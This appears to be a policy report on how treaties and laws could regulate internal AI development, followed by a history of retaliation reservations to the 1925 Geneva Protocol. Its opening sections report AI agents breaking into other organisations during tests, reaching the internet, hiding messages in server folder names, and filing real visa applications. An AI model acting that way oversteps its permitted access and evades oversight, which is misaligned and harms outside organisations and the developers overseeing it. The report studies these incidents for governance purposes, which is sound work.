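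Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI describes as internal-only and "not intended for release", so a clause that took effect only on release would never have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, also took part, but in a version without the safeguards that customers get. A clause about "unreleased models" could miss that version, so "unreleased versions" would be safer wording.

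The result also depends on which verb the treaty uses. "Deploy" would not have covered any of the episode if it meant giving the system to outsiders, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a "transfer" of the model to anyone. "Use" is arguable, because OpenAI was running the model but only to measure it. "Test" plainly covers what happened in July, but not the agents that reached the internet in May, because some of those were still in training. "Develop" covers May, and also July if development includes testing.

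Anthropic had similar accidents. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* says that by mid-September the company had reported that some of its Claude models had broken into three other companies during cybersecurity tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a milder case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

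"Test" is the verb that fits all of Anthropic's cases, with "develop" as a broader alternative. The other dangers of internal use need different verbs:

| Event | Develop | Test | Use | Deploy to others | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reach the internet during training | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Agents break into other organisations during a test | Probably | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
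| A model writes code for its successor | Yes, for the successor | No | Yes | No | No |
| A spy steals a model | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row reflects the fact that a company whose model is stolen has not transferred it. If the thief works for another party to the treaty, that party would breach a ban on "acquiring" such systems. The state where the theft happened would be in breach only if the treaty also required it to keep models secure.

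### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market, which means making the model available for the first time on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" is broader because it includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A system, in the act's terms, includes both a model and the software and connections that let the model do things.

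Pistillo thinks the rules on models usually apply to a company that builds a general-purpose model and keeps it to itself, though a quick reading of the act suggests otherwise. His best argument is that a model can do little until the company connects it to tools, code and data, which makes it part of a system. When the company starts using that system, it puts the system into service. Under Recital 97, the model inside "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the rules on models apply. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also reads "own use" as covering internal deployment, but it does not urge regulators to stretch existing laws.

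Under the same recital, however, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exception covers a model that writes the code for its successor. The company could argue that no customer uses the model, while a regulator could answer that the company could not have built the successor without it, and that the successor is for sale. A recital is also only an aid to interpretation, so a court might give either sentence of the recital less weight than Pistillo does.

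Two further exclusions deal with research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because "sole" rules out a model that also serves another purpose and another recital treats product-oriented research separately. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would qualify, but a large model that improves a company's products would not.

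Article 2(8) is the more serious gap for anyone copying the act into a treaty. It exempts research, testing and development "prior to" a system or model being placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI's internal model was at that stage in July. OpenAI still notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It may have done so because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper note that the code requires detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when the company places it on the market. Officials could therefore learn of an accident without having known what the model could do.

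The act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them, so a private laboratory working only for a defence ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, explicitly addresses internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines "deploy" as making a model available "to a third party", and a company must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model. But large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their models, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment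 of that risk.

The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule". They are confidential, although the bill originally put risk assessments of internal models under its public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company must review its safety measures before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use the model, for how many weeks, or how far the company relies on the results.

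A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. That is understandable given the definition, which has four categories. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two others require someone to have died or been hurt. The fourth covers a model that materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, except in a test designed to bring this out. Agents hid messages in the names of server folders, which might seem close to this, but nobody has shown that they were trying to deceive OpenAI.

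New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same rules on internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state, so officials at least know whom to ask. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. But it only bars companies from deploying a system without complying, and it defines "deploy" as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because officials can demand documents from any developer the bill covers but might not find out that a developer is covered until it releases something.

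This problem would be worse under a treaty with the same trigger. Californian officials can read local newspapers and talk to former employees, and the law protects some employees who report dangers. A foreign government would have much less information, especially if the laboratory belongs to a state that jails people for talking. SB 53 also leaves a gap at the federal level because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

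### Article I of the MIRI draft

The ban in Article I of MIRI's draft applies before release. Each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. "Develop" covers work in the laboratory, and "seek to develop" covers programmes that haven't succeeded yet, which a government could otherwise defend on the ground that it had not developed anything.

Each party must also "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same two verbs in Article IV. A government can prohibit development by passing a law, but to prevent it, the government also has to find out what its laboratories are doing, including the private ones. A state that banned superintelligence but never inspected its AI companies would meet only the requirement to prohibit.

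In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all means reasonably available, and that a state does not breach that duty merely because genocide happens. If a court read Article I the same way, a government would not be in breach just because a company had deceived it. Drafters who want governments to be responsible for every secret project would have to say so in the treaty, and fewer governments would sign.

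The biological convention also covers activity under a state's "control anywhere", but Article I lacks those words. The omission could matter if an American company ran a laboratory through a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. The United States could probably regulate the parent company, so "jurisdictions" may be enough, but adding "or control" would remove the doubt.

Since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, the article also forbids parties to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward" it. The phrase would be very vague on its own, but it covers such activities only "as described in this Treaty", which ties it to the limits on training compute and research.

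The compute limit would have stopped OpenAI's internal model, the main one responsible for the break-in. The first sentence of Article I would not have, because the model was not a superintelligence. OpenAI says it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model of that size almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, but a company that already had such a model when the treaty took effect could keep using it, and the draft has no rule against testing it with the safeguards switched off. This fits MIRI's aim of preventing human extinction, but governments that want fewer break-ins would need a separate rule on how laboratories run the models they already have.

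An existing model could also do the research that the draft restricts, and a party that let it do so would presumably be permitting that research. Adding "whether by people or by an AI system" would make this explicit.

### Naval reactors and military laboratories

Article I contains no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, and some governments would surely ask for one. Nuclear negotiators granted something similar. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid them nuclear-powered submarines, because several states wanted to keep that option. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, therefore needed a rule for uranium that a navy wants as fuel. It is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the agency's agreements with these states, and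 it works as follows:

1. The state tells the agency that it will use the material in a military activity that the treaty allows, and that it will not make explosives with it in the meantime.
2. The two sides agree an arrangement under which inspections stop, but only while the material is in that activity.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
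4. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it.

For decades no state used the paragraph. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire submarines with help from the United States and Britain, whose own submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The worry is that the next state to invoke the paragraph could cite Australia, which few people suspect of wanting a bomb, as a precedent for keeping weapons-grade uranium away from inspectors for years. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors.

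Suppose an AI treaty let a party withdraw chips from monitoring for "military activities not prohibited by this agreement", such as defending its own networks. If it withdrew 10,000 H100s for a year and ran them at half their 16-bit capacity, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 160 times the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans a training run.

The gap would also be harder to police than the nuclear one. Inspectors can weigh returned uranium to check for a shortage, but chips used in a banned training run come back largely unchanged. The state has gained a model, which at a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive.

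Companies would also have a reason to use a military exemption. A laboratory with a defence contract could describe its next training run as military and continue, much as the EU AI Act's military exclusion would allow. Rival governments would assume the worst about the laboratory's work and claim the same exemption. The treaty might soon bind only civilian developers, whose accidents are more likely to become public.

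The Chemical Weapons Convention allows armies the small amounts of nerve agent they need to test masks and antidotes, but a state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total for all permitted purposes. The state must declare the facilities that make these chemicals and open them to inspection, except for laboratories working with very small amounts. If the United States and China refused to sign an AI treaty without a military exception, the drafters could copy this approach. The exception could let militaries run existing models but not train new ones, and could require them to declare their chips and keep the number below a ceiling.

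### Trade secrets, safety research and the line between testing and use

Companies will object that an unreleased model is their most valuable secret. California addressed this by keeping the summaries confidential, limiting access to officials who need them, and letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. That is tolerable when the summaries go to a state emergency office, but under a treaty they might go to a rival government that wants to know how the model works. A treaty could partly solve this by having each developer give the details to its own government, which would tell other governments only that a covered system exists, how much compute was used to build it and what it has permission to do. Officials would still have to take the company's summary on trust, a weakness Kwon and Casper find in SB 53. Inspecting laboratories would help, but it would also put the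 secrets at more risk.

The loss of safety research worries me-too companies and independent researchers alike, and with good reason.

OpenAI tested its model with the safeguards switched off to find out the worst it could do. Firms that copy leading developers' products rely on the tests those developers publish, as do academics. If a treaty banned tests like OpenAI's, developers would know less about the models they release.

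A licence is the obvious compromise, and existing laws offer some wording for one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the developer has to judge that risk beforehand, and OpenAI believed its test was sealed. EU chemicals law, which Pistillo uses to interpret the AI Act, is more concrete. It counts work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year.

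An AI treaty could combine the two ideas: "A party may license safety tests of a covered system, up to a stated amount of computing, in a declared facility with no connection to outside networks." The last condition would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents got out through an internet-connected server that supplied them with software. It would also inconvenience researchers, who would have to bring software in by hand, and a dishonest employee could still carry a model out.

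Kwon and Casper point out that testing and use often cannot be told apart. When a model helps engineers write code, it does useful work while the engineers learn how to improve it. A model can also drift between testing and use. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February. By March it may have very different abilities, although the company never made a change large enough to count under its own rules.

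A treaty could avoid having to define "extensive" internal use by restricting anyone who "operates" a covered system, from the first training run onwards, and then listing what is allowed. It could also attach extra duties to permissions such as access to an outside network or the power to start a training run. An inspector could check a company's records for these permissions more easily than judge whether use was "extensive". Companies would object to the paperwork, but only the few with covered systems would have to do it.

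Even a well-drafted licence will sometimes fail, so the parties would need to hear about accidents. CNA reports that no US federal rule generally requires companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour they discover. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an under secretary of war to design a process. The detailed practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary. Without a national duty to report, a government would have little information to share through a warning channel such as the one the United States and China have agreed to set up.

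GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, and to include training, testing and internal use as well as released products. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, and trials of a "safe harbor" that would give companies some protection if they report early and candidly. That protection matters more between states, because a government that admits to an accident may give its rivals proof of a breach. A treaty could say that a prompt report does not count as evidence of a violation unless the party broke the rules deliberately.

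The reporting deadline also matters. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June. That would have left eleven days to stop the test, though the recipient would have had to take the report more seriously than OpenAI's on-call staff took the alert.

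## Reservations and retaliation exceptions in existing treaties

Governments sometimes accept a weapons ban only on condition that it ends if an enemy breaks it. Dozens of states attached this condition to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids gas and germ warfare, and this made the treaty little more than a promise not to use these weapons first. Britain, France and Russia have since dropped the condition, while the United States, China and India formally keep it. It is harder to establish whether the threat of retaliation ever stopped an army from using gas.

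### A promise not to go first

The protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, but other delegations objected that countries without a chemical industry would have no way to counter countries with one, according to Zanders in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. They also worried about the Soviet Union, which did not attend. Brazil's delegate warned that law-abiding members would be dangerously exposed if a powerful state remained outside. France sought, but did not get, an assurance that the other countries would combine their strength against any country that started a war. The protocol provides for no inspections or penalties, so many governments saw their own gas as the surest way to make others comply.

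The parties promised only "as between themselves", and Zanders therefore describes the protocol as a contract. If one belligerent breaks it, the victim may reply with the same weapons. Many governments spelled out both limits in a reservation. The usual wording, which Zanders quotes, has two parts:

- The protocol binds the state "only in relation to States that have ratified it or acceded to it".
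- The state "shall cease to be bound" towards "any State whose armed forces or whose allies' armed forces fail to comply".

Under the words "cease to be bound," once an enemy has fired one gas shell, the reserving state may use any amount of gas against it for the rest of the war, even if the enemy stops. The reservation also leaves open who decides whether the enemy has used gas, so a government could invent an attack, or believe a false report from the front, and consider itself released.

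The reference to allies extends the exception. Britain's reservation covered any enemy whose allies failed to respect the ban. Japan used gas in China from 1937 and became Germany's ally in 1940. From the end of 1941, when Britain was at war with both countries, it could have argued that Japan's use of gas in China released it from its promise to Germany, whatever the German army had done. Some states went further and kept a right to use these weapons against any coalition that included a non-member, according to *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. A member could then lose its protection by accepting help from a neighbour that had never joined.

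The Netherlands and the United States made narrower reservations. Both kept the right to retaliate with gas against a gas attack but promised other parties never to use biological weapons, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico made no reservations. If Zanders is right about the contract, they could have retaliated anyway, and the reservations mainly removed doubt about that right and extended it to cover the enemy's allies.

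### Who reserved and who withdrew

An old list of parties in the same summary marks nearly 40 states whose duty to observe the ban lapses once an enemy breaks it. The list omits the reservations of several other states, including Israel and North Korea, so the true figure is above 40. Some states inherited a reservation from their former colonial ruler. According to SIPRI, this happened when a newly independent state declared that it was taking over the ruler's membership, unless the ruler had already withdrawn the reservation.

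A state can withdraw a reservation without anyone's consent by notifying the government that keeps the treaty's records, in this case France. Most withdrawals came after the Cold War:

| When | Whole reservation withdrawn | Biological part only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | Ireland | |
| 1986–1989 | Australia, New Zealand | |
| 1990–1992 | Czechoslovakia, Mongolia, Bulgaria, Chile, Romania, Spain | United Kingdom, Canada |
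| 1995–1999 | Netherlands, France, South Africa, Belgium, Canada, Estonia | |
| 2001–2002 | Russia, United Kingdom | South Korea |
| 2014 | Portugal | |

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had pressed for years for the withdrawal of reservations that allowed retaliation. A paper for Pugwash (2003), a network of scientists that works on disarmament, lists this withdrawal among the convention's long-standing commitments, which it traces to the review conferences of 1980, 1986, 1991 and 1996. Britain announced the partial withdrawal of its reservation at the 1991 conference. Hansard (1991) records a minister telling Parliament that Britain gave up the right "to retaliate in kind if biological weapons were used against us". Britain had kept that right for the convention's first sixteen years in force, even though it had promised not to own biological weapons.

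The archived reference page *Geneva Protocol* lists 23 states that still hold reservations, but a few of these are doubtful, which leaves about twenty. According to NTI's older list, Syria's reservation only denied recognition to Israel. Thailand's accession documents don't seem to contain a reservation. Serbia's parliament voted in 2009 to withdraw its reservation, but France apparently never received the notice.

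Nearly all of the 23 have also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids using gas even in retaliation, so they can no longer lawfully use it under their reservations. Only Israel, which signed the convention but never ratified it, and North Korea, which never signed it, have not joined. States joining the protocol now don't seem to want a retaliation exception. Honduras joined in 2025 and Andorra in 2026, both without reservations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*.

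### How a reservation works in both directions

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties identifies a reservation by its intended effect, "however phrased or named". It does not formally cover older treaties, but lawyers treat most of its rules on reservations as general law. Three articles do the main work:

1. Article 19 lets a state make a reservation when it joins, unless the treaty forbids reservations, permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose".
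2. Article 20 lets other parties object. As a rule, a party that stays silent for twelve months has accepted the reservation. A party that objects still has treaty relations with the reserving state unless it clearly says that it does not want them.
3. Article 21 changes the treaty between the reserving state and each party that accepted the reservation, to the same extent for both. It leaves the treaty unchanged between any two other parties.

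France reserved a right to retaliate, but Germany and Switzerland did not. If France and Germany were at war and a German ally used gas, France could use gas against Germany. Under Article 21, Germany could rely on France's reservation too, so if a French ally used gas, Germany could use it against France. In a war between Germany and Switzerland, an ally's use of gas would not release either side from the ban. The protocol's obligations therefore differed slightly from one pair of states to another, and a general had to know which ones applied to each enemy.

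A retaliation reservation is reciprocal, so a state that makes one exposes its own soldiers to whatever it has reserved the right to do. This may have made other parties less inclined to object.

In most cases, each state decides for itself whether a reservation passes the object-and-purpose test. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Reservations in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Validity* (2025). Albania, the Soviet Union and several other states, most of them communist, reserved the right to withhold prisoner-of-war protection from captives convicted of war crimes. Australia, Barbados, Britain and the United States objected that the reservation was invalid. Kolb thinks the objectors had a good case, but both groups stayed in the conventions and the disagreement remained.

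Whether the Geneva Protocol's reservations pass this test depends on the protocol's purpose. A right to reply with gas defeats the purpose if it was to abolish gas warfare, but fits well if it was only to stop anyone from starting it. The phrase "as between themselves" supports the narrower purpose, although the preamble describes gas warfare as condemned by the general opinion of the civilised world, without mentioning who uses gas first.

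### Where armies used gas

Supporters of the exception argue that an army will not use gas if it expects gas in return. If they are right, armies should have used it mostly against enemies who could not answer. The main cases between 1935 and 1988 fit this prediction:

| War | Could the other side answer with gas? | Did the attacker use gas? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | No | Yes |
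| Japan in China, 1937–1945 | Hardly | Yes, often |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–1945 | Yes | Almost never |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–1945 | Yes | No |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941–1945 | Yes | Isolated reports |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–1988 | Not at first | Yes, often |

Italy joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without a reservation. It invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and the Dutch Treaty Database records that Ethiopia joined four days later. Italy was then fully bound not to use gas against Ethiopia. In December, Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on troops who had few masks and no gas of their own. Italy defended the attacks by citing Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman. Ethiopia had used no gas, so even a reservation allowing retaliation would not have covered Italy's use of it.

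**China.** Japan signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970. Its army used irritant gases in China, and later the blistering agents mustard gas and lewisite. China had joined in 1929 but had almost no means of retaliating in kind. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan continued to use gas. Japanese forces did not stop at once in China, but they almost never used gas against Americans. This contrast is perhaps the best evidence for deterrence, because the same army with the same weapons treated two enemies differently.

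**Europe.** All the great powers except the United States and Japan had ratified the protocol before the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Even so, the main combatants did not use gas weapons against each other, according to NTI. There were reported exceptions on the eastern front, where German troops forced poisonous smoke or gas into tunnels and quarries near Odesa and Kerch, killing Soviet soldiers and civilians hiding there. The Soviet Union had gas but did not retaliate with it.

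Iran and Iraq had both belonged to the Geneva Protocol for about half a century when Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983. Iraq added nerve agents the next year. By common estimates, its chemical weapons injured or killed about 100,000 Iranian troops. Iran was entitled to retaliate but had no chemical weapons at the start of the war, though it later acquired some ability to produce them. UN investigators examined Iraqi soldiers with gas injuries but could not establish that Iran had caused them.

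The pattern suggests that fear of retaliation deterred the use of gas, but it would look the same if masks were the reason. An army that owns gas usually owns masks too, and gas does much less harm to troops who have masks and know how to use them. Italy and Japan may have used gas against the Ethiopians and the Chinese because it worked well there, and Germany may have avoided it in the west because it would have achieved little.

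### Fear, military habit and taboo

Wartime records show that leaders worried about retaliation. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could have retaliated against British cities. In 1943, a German chemical industry expert told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. The Allies had no such weapon, but the expert's mistaken warning may have helped to restrain Germany.

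Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why Britain and Germany kept the ban on gas, because it did not protect cities from ordinary bombs. In 1939 both countries held back from bombing civilians, and each could answer the other's raids, but that restraint broke down within a year. *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, asks why the two countries kept the limit on gas but abandoned those on bombing and submarine warfare. A clear rule was evidently not enough either. A 1936 protocol, which both countries had accepted, forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. It was at least as precise as the ban on gas, but it collapsed even sooner than the restraint on bombing.

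Legro's own explanation is the culture of military organisations, meaning the beliefs about how to fight that armed forces develop in peacetime. British airmen believed in bombing an enemy's homeland and German submariners in attacking trade, so both resisted the limits. Neither army had made gas part of its way of fighting. Gas slowed an advance, depended on the weather and required special units, and generals seldom asked for it.

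This also helps explain why accidents did not set off a gas war. In September 1939 a Polish mine filled with mustard gas killed German soldiers near the town of Jasło. Germany could have treated the explosion as a first use and retaliated, as a pure theory of retaliation would predict. Instead it used the incident for propaganda.

Legro's argument has a weakness, because military culture may itself be partly a product of fear or law. An army that expects the enemy to reply with gas, or expects its own government to forbid its use, has little reason to train for a gas war. Not all military organisations were hostile to gas, either. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service joined the chemical industry in lobbying against the protocol, and NTI credits them with keeping it from a Senate vote in the 1920s. The service had far less influence over how the rest of the army planned to fight.

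Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), gives most weight to stigma in explaining why states held back from using gas. States condemned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before any army had an effective one, so gas was never an ordinary weapon. Price asks why governments feared gas so much when it killed roughly 100,000 people in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead and far fewer than high explosive killed. Leaders in 1940 accepted the bombing of their own capitals but still believed they should not be the first to use gas. Price argues that fear of retaliation with gas depends partly on a prior belief that gas is uniquely terrible.

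He also argues that gas was used in Ethiopia because the taboo began as a rule among countries that called themselves civilised, and European governments often left colonial peoples outside it. The protocol's language supports him, since it appeals to the opinion of "the civilized world". An Italian general who thought of Ethiopians as savages could gas them without feeling that he had broken the rule. But Ethiopia was also unable to retaliate, so the case fits deterrence just as well.

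Soldiers may not have shared the taboo at first. In 1920 a commission of officers advising the League of Nations called gas "a fundamentally cruel method" of war but no crueller than some others, provided that armies used it only against combatants. Zanders shows that the League's members kept returning to the subject largely because of press and public attention. Moral feeling cannot have held back the German leadership, which murdered more than two million people with gas in camps and vans. If a taboo kept Germany from using gas on the battlefield, it must have done so through the generals or through fear of how others would respond.

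American restraint in not using gas against Japan in 1945 is the hardest case to explain by deterrence. The United States had plenty of gas and had not ratified the protocol, and Japan could no longer do much to retaliate. American planners had even considered gas for attacks on fortified islands. Roosevelt had said in 1943 that civilised opinion had "outlawed" these weapons, and in the same statement he promised to answer any Axis use in kind. This is one reason historians find it so difficult to separate the taboo from the threat.

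Each explanation seems strongest on a different part of the record. Fear of retaliation, or whether the enemy had masks, best explains which enemies armies chose to gas. Legro best explains the incidents that did not escalate. Price explains why governments singled out gas and why the United States held back when it had little to fear.

### The cost of a credible threat

A government that threatens to answer a gas attack with gas needs the gas itself, shells or bombs to carry it, trained crews, and depots close enough to the front for a quick reply. An army that has all this can also strike first, when gas works best because the victims may not be wearing masks.

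Britain had kept its gas for retaliation only. In June 1940, with a German invasion apparently weeks away, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed, whether or not Germany had used any. An officer on his staff objected on principle, but Churchill supported the preparations. The invasion never came, and the gas was not used. The episode suggests that a desperate government will treat a retaliatory stock like any other weapon.

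Stocks can also cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use them. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas injured more than 600 Allied servicemen and sailors, over 80 of whom died. It also killed an unknown number of townspeople. Doctors didn't know what they were treating because the cargo was secret.

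Other governments can, at best, see depots and crews, but not how the owner intends to use them. A neighbour that finds a thousand tonnes of mustard gas cannot tell whether the owner plans to retaliate with it or attack first, and will probably build a stock of its own. The owner then cites that stock as the reason for keeping its gas. The Cold War left two enormous arsenals of this kind. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States declared about 28,000.

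Secrecy would reduce the suspicion, but it would also weaken the threat. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, though it may still be useful for a surprise attack. Germany hid its nerve agents so well that the Allies did not learn what they were until the end of the war.

### Closing the exception

The two later conventions closed the retaliation exception by banning stockpiles. A state that obeys the Biological Weapons Convention has no biological weapons with which to retaliate. The convention's first article does not mention use. Under another article, the convention does not detract from duties under the Geneva Protocol, so a lawyer could argue that reservations to the protocol also survived. In 1996 the parties confirmed their understanding that the convention effectively forbids use too.

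The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out retaliation in kind more clearly than the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It bans possession, use and "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", so even a plan to retaliate with them would be a breach. The words "never under any circumstances" also mean that a party stays bound after an enemy breaks the rule. Zanders contrasts this with the 1925 protocol, which was a contract between its parties, whereas each party to the convention commits itself separately, whatever any other state does. In place of retaliation, Article X gives a party under chemical attack the right to ask for help, such as protective equipment, decontamination and medical treatment, though that party might reasonably find this an inadequate substitute during the attack.

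Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention says that the convention's articles "shall not be subject to reservations". States may make reservations to its annexes, but only if these are compatible with its object and purpose. The United States Senate objected to this when it approved the convention in 1997, and required the president to tell the other parties that the Senate kept its constitutional right to attach reservations. Under the Senate's conditions and domestic law, the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not take samples out of the country for analysis. Neither rule is called a reservation, but both have a similar effect because they limit what the United States will do under the convention.

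The US government was long among the least willing to give up the right to retaliate. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether but renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, and the US reservation of 1975 kept the right to retaliate with gas against a gas attack. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined.

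On 13 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush abandoned that demand and announced that the United States would forswear chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state" once the convention took effect. Negotiators finished the text the following year, and it entered into force in April 1997. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in July 2023. Its 1975 reservation is still on the list, but because of the convention it no longer has any effect on gas.

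Governments accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on possession because it came with declarations, inspections and scheduled destruction. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had none of these, so a state that gave up its right to retaliate would have depended entirely on its enemies' honesty. The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial exception, since states accepted it without inspections, but the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of it.

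### Reprisals against civilians

A state without a retaliation exception may still claim a right of reprisal under the general law of war. Reprisals come with conditions that the gas reservations lacked. The state must be trying to make its enemy return to the law, have no milder means that would work, act proportionately, and stop once the enemy complies.

Even with these conditions, reprisals seldom harm the people who broke the law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which updated the Geneva Conventions, therefore bans reprisals against civilians, civilian property, crops and water supplies, cultural monuments, the natural environment, and dams and nuclear power stations. The protocol had 174 parties by 2023. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

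The United Kingdom ratified in 1998 with a statement that keeps part of the older right. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or on most of these protected objects, Britain considers itself entitled to take measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid. It set limits on what it would do:

- Britain must first give a formal warning, and the enemy must ignore it.
- The decision must come from the highest level of government.
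- The only permitted aim is to make the enemy stop its violations.
- The measures must not be disproportionate and must end when the violations end.
- They may not include anything that the 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit, so prisoners of war and people in occupied territory remain protected.

The British statement sets out what must be done before retaliating, who must approve it and when it must stop, whereas a gas reservation establishes only that the ban has ended. A weakness of the British statement is that it lets Britain judge whether the enemy's attacks were serious and deliberate. It also can't authorise the use of gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids in all circumstances.

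The United Kingdom calls the text a statement, but the name does not matter under the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation. The text looks like a reservation because it keeps a right that the treaty removes, and it may well be a valid one. Kolb argues in his Lieber Institute article that states cannot use reservations to reduce the rights of people in enemy hands, but he does not extend this argument to the part of Additional Protocol I that governs attacks, which contains most of the reprisal bans.

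In 2000 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians, a rule that would bind Britain regardless of its statement. Britain's 2004 military manual rejects the tribunal's reasoning as inconsistent with what states do.

Supporters of the British position say that a government whose cities are under attack needs some lawful threat, because complaints will not stop an enemy that bombs civilians. But both sides usually believe they are retaliating. Germany named its flying bombs and rockets *Vergeltungswaffen* (retaliation weapons) and described them as a response to British bombing. By then, British leaders had for years cited the Blitz to justify that bombing.

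### Deterrence by other means

Shortly before the American renunciation, the Gulf War tested whether a state could deter a chemical attack without intending to reply in kind. When the war began in January 1991, Iraq had a large stock of chemical weapons and recent experience of using them. James Baker, the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Bush had decided beforehand not to answer a chemical attack with chemical or nuclear weapons. Baker warned Iraq that the United States would remove its government if it used chemical weapons, and he deliberately left the impression that a nuclear reply was possible. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition. Its commanders may have feared for the regime, or they may have been unable to organise an attack under constant bombing against troops with protective suits.

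Later governments have also responded to gas attacks with conventional weapons. In 2017 and 2018 the United States fired missiles at Syrian military sites after chemical attacks on Syrian towns, and Britain and France joined the 2018 strikes. The 2017 strikes did not prevent the 2018 attack, so this kind of deterrence is unreliable too.

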